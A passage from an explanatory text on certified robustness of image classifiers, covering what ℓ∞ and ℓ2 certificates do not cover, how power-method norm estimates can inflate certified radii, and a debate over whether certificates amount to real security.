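A certificate applies to only one perturbation set. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 does not cover a change of 9/255 to a single pixel. An ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 on an ImageNet photograph does not cover a change of one brightness step to every pixel, because that change has an ℓ2 norm of 1.52. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along sharp edges, a change far larger than any ℓ∞ radius in use. These certificates also do not cover attacks that tamper with the training data or steal the model.

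Certified accuracy is also measured on a particular test set, and it may be lower on images from another camera or country. Small samples add uncertainty. With 1,000 test images, the 71.1% certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues report has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Many Lipschitz certifiers estimate a layer's norm with the power method, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. This estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. If each of 20 layers has a true norm of 1 and an estimate of 0.98, the certified radius is 50% too large. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this error. Hu and colleagues train at reduced precision and approximate their rotations, restoring exact orthogonality once per pass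 through the data. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that whether L is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Finally, a stable answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, but identifying them requires labels, which a deployed classifier's inputs don't have.

### Whether certificates provide security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their criticism of current practice on this last gap. They argue that in deployment the certified radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, although papers usually present it as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example. The input being certified may already be adversarial, so a certificate cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. They warn that the result could be "more security theater than actual security" if someone treats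 a certificate as a security guarantee and drops other protections. They also recommend restricting access to certificates, because an attacker who can see them learns where not to search.

The strongest reply is that a certificate can make an attack harmless without detecting it. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the received input has a certified radius of at least ε in the same norm. The original input then lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays the same under this limit, but object that it may still be wrong and that the attacker may exceed the limit.

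A one-dimensional example shows why the limit on how far an attacker can move an input matters. Suppose a classifier answers A below zero and B above it, each input's certified radius is its distance from zero, and the deployer accepts only inputs certified at ε = 0.5. An attacker starts with an input at −0.3, which belongs to class A. Moving it by 0.5 brings it to 0.2, where the certified radius is too small and the deployer rejects it. If the attacker can move it by 0.9, it reaches 0.6, and the deployer accepts the wrong answer with a valid certificate.

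Cullen and colleagues also accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent. They base this prediction on an analogy with differential privacy, where formal guarantees can be used as advertising, and offer no evidence from deployed classifiers. Their technical point is sound, so every certificate should come with its norm, its radius and the assumed limits on the attacker. The certificate still protects against attackers who stay within those limits.
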